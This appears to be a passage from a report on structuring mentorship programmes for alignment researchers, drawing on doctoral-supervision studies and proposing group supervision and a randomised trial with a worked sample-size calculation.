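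Physics doctorates show how both early and late matching can fail. Verostek and colleagues identified two kinds of student at higher risk of leaving. Some arrived with broad interests and struggled to find a group, while others joined one early because they liked the topic and then had problems with the mentor. In an earlier analysis of 20 interviews, Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2023) reported that students whose search went badly felt isolated and feared falling behind their peers. Students also wanted more structure and advice from their departments. Late matching therefore needs a timetable and organised meetings with mentors, and early matching needs an easy way for students to change mentors. *Data-Driven by Design* (2026) describes physics and astrophysics programmes where applicants name possible advisers, which may explain why so many students had an adviser in their first year.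 But some astrophysics students who were unhappy with their research found it hard to switch groups, and nobody had told them which staff decided the placements.

Trainees also need more than one mentor to choose from. In *Choosing to succeed*, Pavliuk and Zhuchkova (2025) surveyed 1,796 doctoral students in Russia, 11% of whom said that no one else at their university worked on their topic. The odds of difficulties with the supervisor were about 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in how much a student's choice reflected this lack of alternatives. These students were also less confident of finishing. The survey was done only once, and students who dislike their supervisor may be more likely to say they had no choice. Still, a programme with 20 mentors would do better to cover ten topics with two mentors each than 20 topics with one each.

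In biology, doctoral students usually try several mentors in turn before choosing one. *Doctoral student experiences in biological sciences laboratory rotations* (2019) reports interviews with 42 students, who used their rotations to explore topics and learn what each laboratory was like to work in, but worried about funding. A fellowship that pays everyone centrally avoids that problem. However, three two-week rotations would use up half of a twelve-week programme. In the group design, one of the two mentors could instead swap with a mentor from another group halfway through. Every trainee would then work with three mentors without changing project, and the swap would take no extra mentor hours.

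### Topics and second mentors

In most programmes, mentors and trainees choose the topic together. At Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows develop research directions with their mentors and work more independently as the programme goes on. In the staged design, new trainees should probably choose from projects that mentors have already checked, because 24 minutes a week is too little time to fix a bad one. Those who continue could then propose their own projects, ideally on topics moderately distant from the mentor's main work.

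A second mentor is most useful if they offer something the first does not. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) compared 250,838 American doctoral students by how long ago their advisers had finished their own doctorates. Students whose advisers had finished more than 20 years earlier published slightly less than those whose advisers had finished within the past ten, and their odds of getting an American faculty job within five years were about 28% lower. (Hong and colleagues report this as 27.5% higher odds for students of the newer advisers, but their confidence intervals fit the 28% figure.) In most fields, though, students of the senior advisers were more likely to keep working with the adviser's contacts without the adviser.

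Hong and colleagues also suggest that senior advisers pass on research taste, because their students' papers scored higher on a citation-based measure of how much a paper breaks with earlier literature. The difference was tiny and disappeared after they allowed for the advisers' own scores. They recommend that junior and senior faculty advise students together, although they studied no students with two advisers. Pavliuk and Zhuchkova also propose a younger second supervisor, who would gain experience of supervising. Pairing a long-established mentor with a newer one in each group is therefore reasonable, but one of them should have the final say on each project.

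### Evaluations and trials for employers

Employers want structured evaluations from mentors, but they may learn little more from separate marks for each quality than from one overall mark. A better form would have mentors describe what the trainee did at particular moments, such as when the first experiment failed or when the mentor proposed something the trainee thought was wrong. The group design has an advantage because two mentors see everyone's work. If they complete the form separately, the programme can check how often they agree before employers rely on the evaluations.

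Some employers also wanted four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four or five times as many candidates. If the 16 individual places in the staged design went to four-week trials, they could take 48 people in twelve weeks, which is only three times as many. To reach four or five times, mentors would have to spend less time on each candidate.

A programme could get some of the benefit by ending the group stage with a two-week sprint like Nanda's and letting employers set some of the tasks. MATS Research found that employers want fellows to practise on large shared codebases, where they submit changes for other engineers to review. The sprint could include a day of this practice, in which trainees also have to find faulty code written by an AI agent.

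### When trainees start to supervise

Trainees can help others before they are ready to set a research direction. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students said they had learned the techniques for their experiments mainly from postdocs or more senior students. In the staged design, 12 of the 16 continuing trainees could each attend one group's weekly meeting and answer technical questions between meetings, without using any mentor hours.

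SPAR usually looks for mentors with the research experience of a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows may lead projects only on topics close to their existing research, and undergraduates may lead them only in exceptional cases. Keeping new mentors close to their own research is sensible, since someone who has finished one project knows the likely mistakes in that area but not in others.

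The programme could later replace one mentor with a successful former trainee in half of the 12 groups. That would free 12 hours of mentor time a week, enough for three more groups, or 15 more trainees. In the growth model, the field grows faster when trainees start mentoring sooner, but only if the trainees they teach are as likely to become mentors as earlier ones. Each group should therefore keep one experienced mentor, and the programme should compare the groups' work before replacing more mentors.

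### A randomised comparison

A programme could test whether new trainees need individual supervision. It would admit people as usual, then randomly assign them to twelve weeks of individual or group supervision. Both arms would have the same stipend, computing, office and support from research managers, then compete for second-stage places under the same rules. Three years after each person started, someone who didn't know which arm they had been in would check whether they were still working on alignment. The analysis would count everyone in the arm they were assigned to, including people who left early.

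The number of trainees required depends on the size of the difference the programme wants to detect. If 80% of one arm and 65% of the other were still in the field, the number needed in each arm would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.65)² = 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225 ≈ 135

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The two products in the middle measure how much retention varies by chance within each arm.

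With 80 mentor hours per round, a programme could supervise 28 people individually (56 hours) and 30 in six groups (24 hours). Five rounds would give 140 people supervised individually and 150 supervised in groups. At three rounds a year, the rate MATS now runs, a programme could recruit them in under two years. MATS, with about 120 fellows per cohort, would need three cohorts to recruit as many.

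A sixth round would be wise. People in the same group share mentors, so a bad group could lose several members at once, and their outcomes aren't fully independent. If the correlation between members' outcomes were 0.05, the collective arm would need 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 times as many people, or about 162. Some participants will also be hard to trace after three years. A trial that started in January 2027 would have results in 2031.

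Even a clearly higher retention rate under individual supervision would not settle which design to use, because the group design trains more people. At 80% retention, the individual design's 40 trainees would leave 32 people in the field, while at 65% the group design's 100 would leave 65. The programme would also need to know how good those people were. A panel could score research plans from both arms without knowing which arm each plan came from, and trainees could predict the results of experiments at the start and after twelve weeks. The follow-up should record whether people now choose their own research questions and when they first supervised someone.

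The trial would be too small for some of these comparisons. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share who become mentors would take about 430 people in each arm. With 135 people in each arm, the margin of error on the difference in retention would be about 11 percentage points, so finding no clear difference would not prove the two starts equally good. Distinguishing 80% retention from 75% would take nearly 1,100 people in each arm, so several programmes would have to run the same trial and pool their results.
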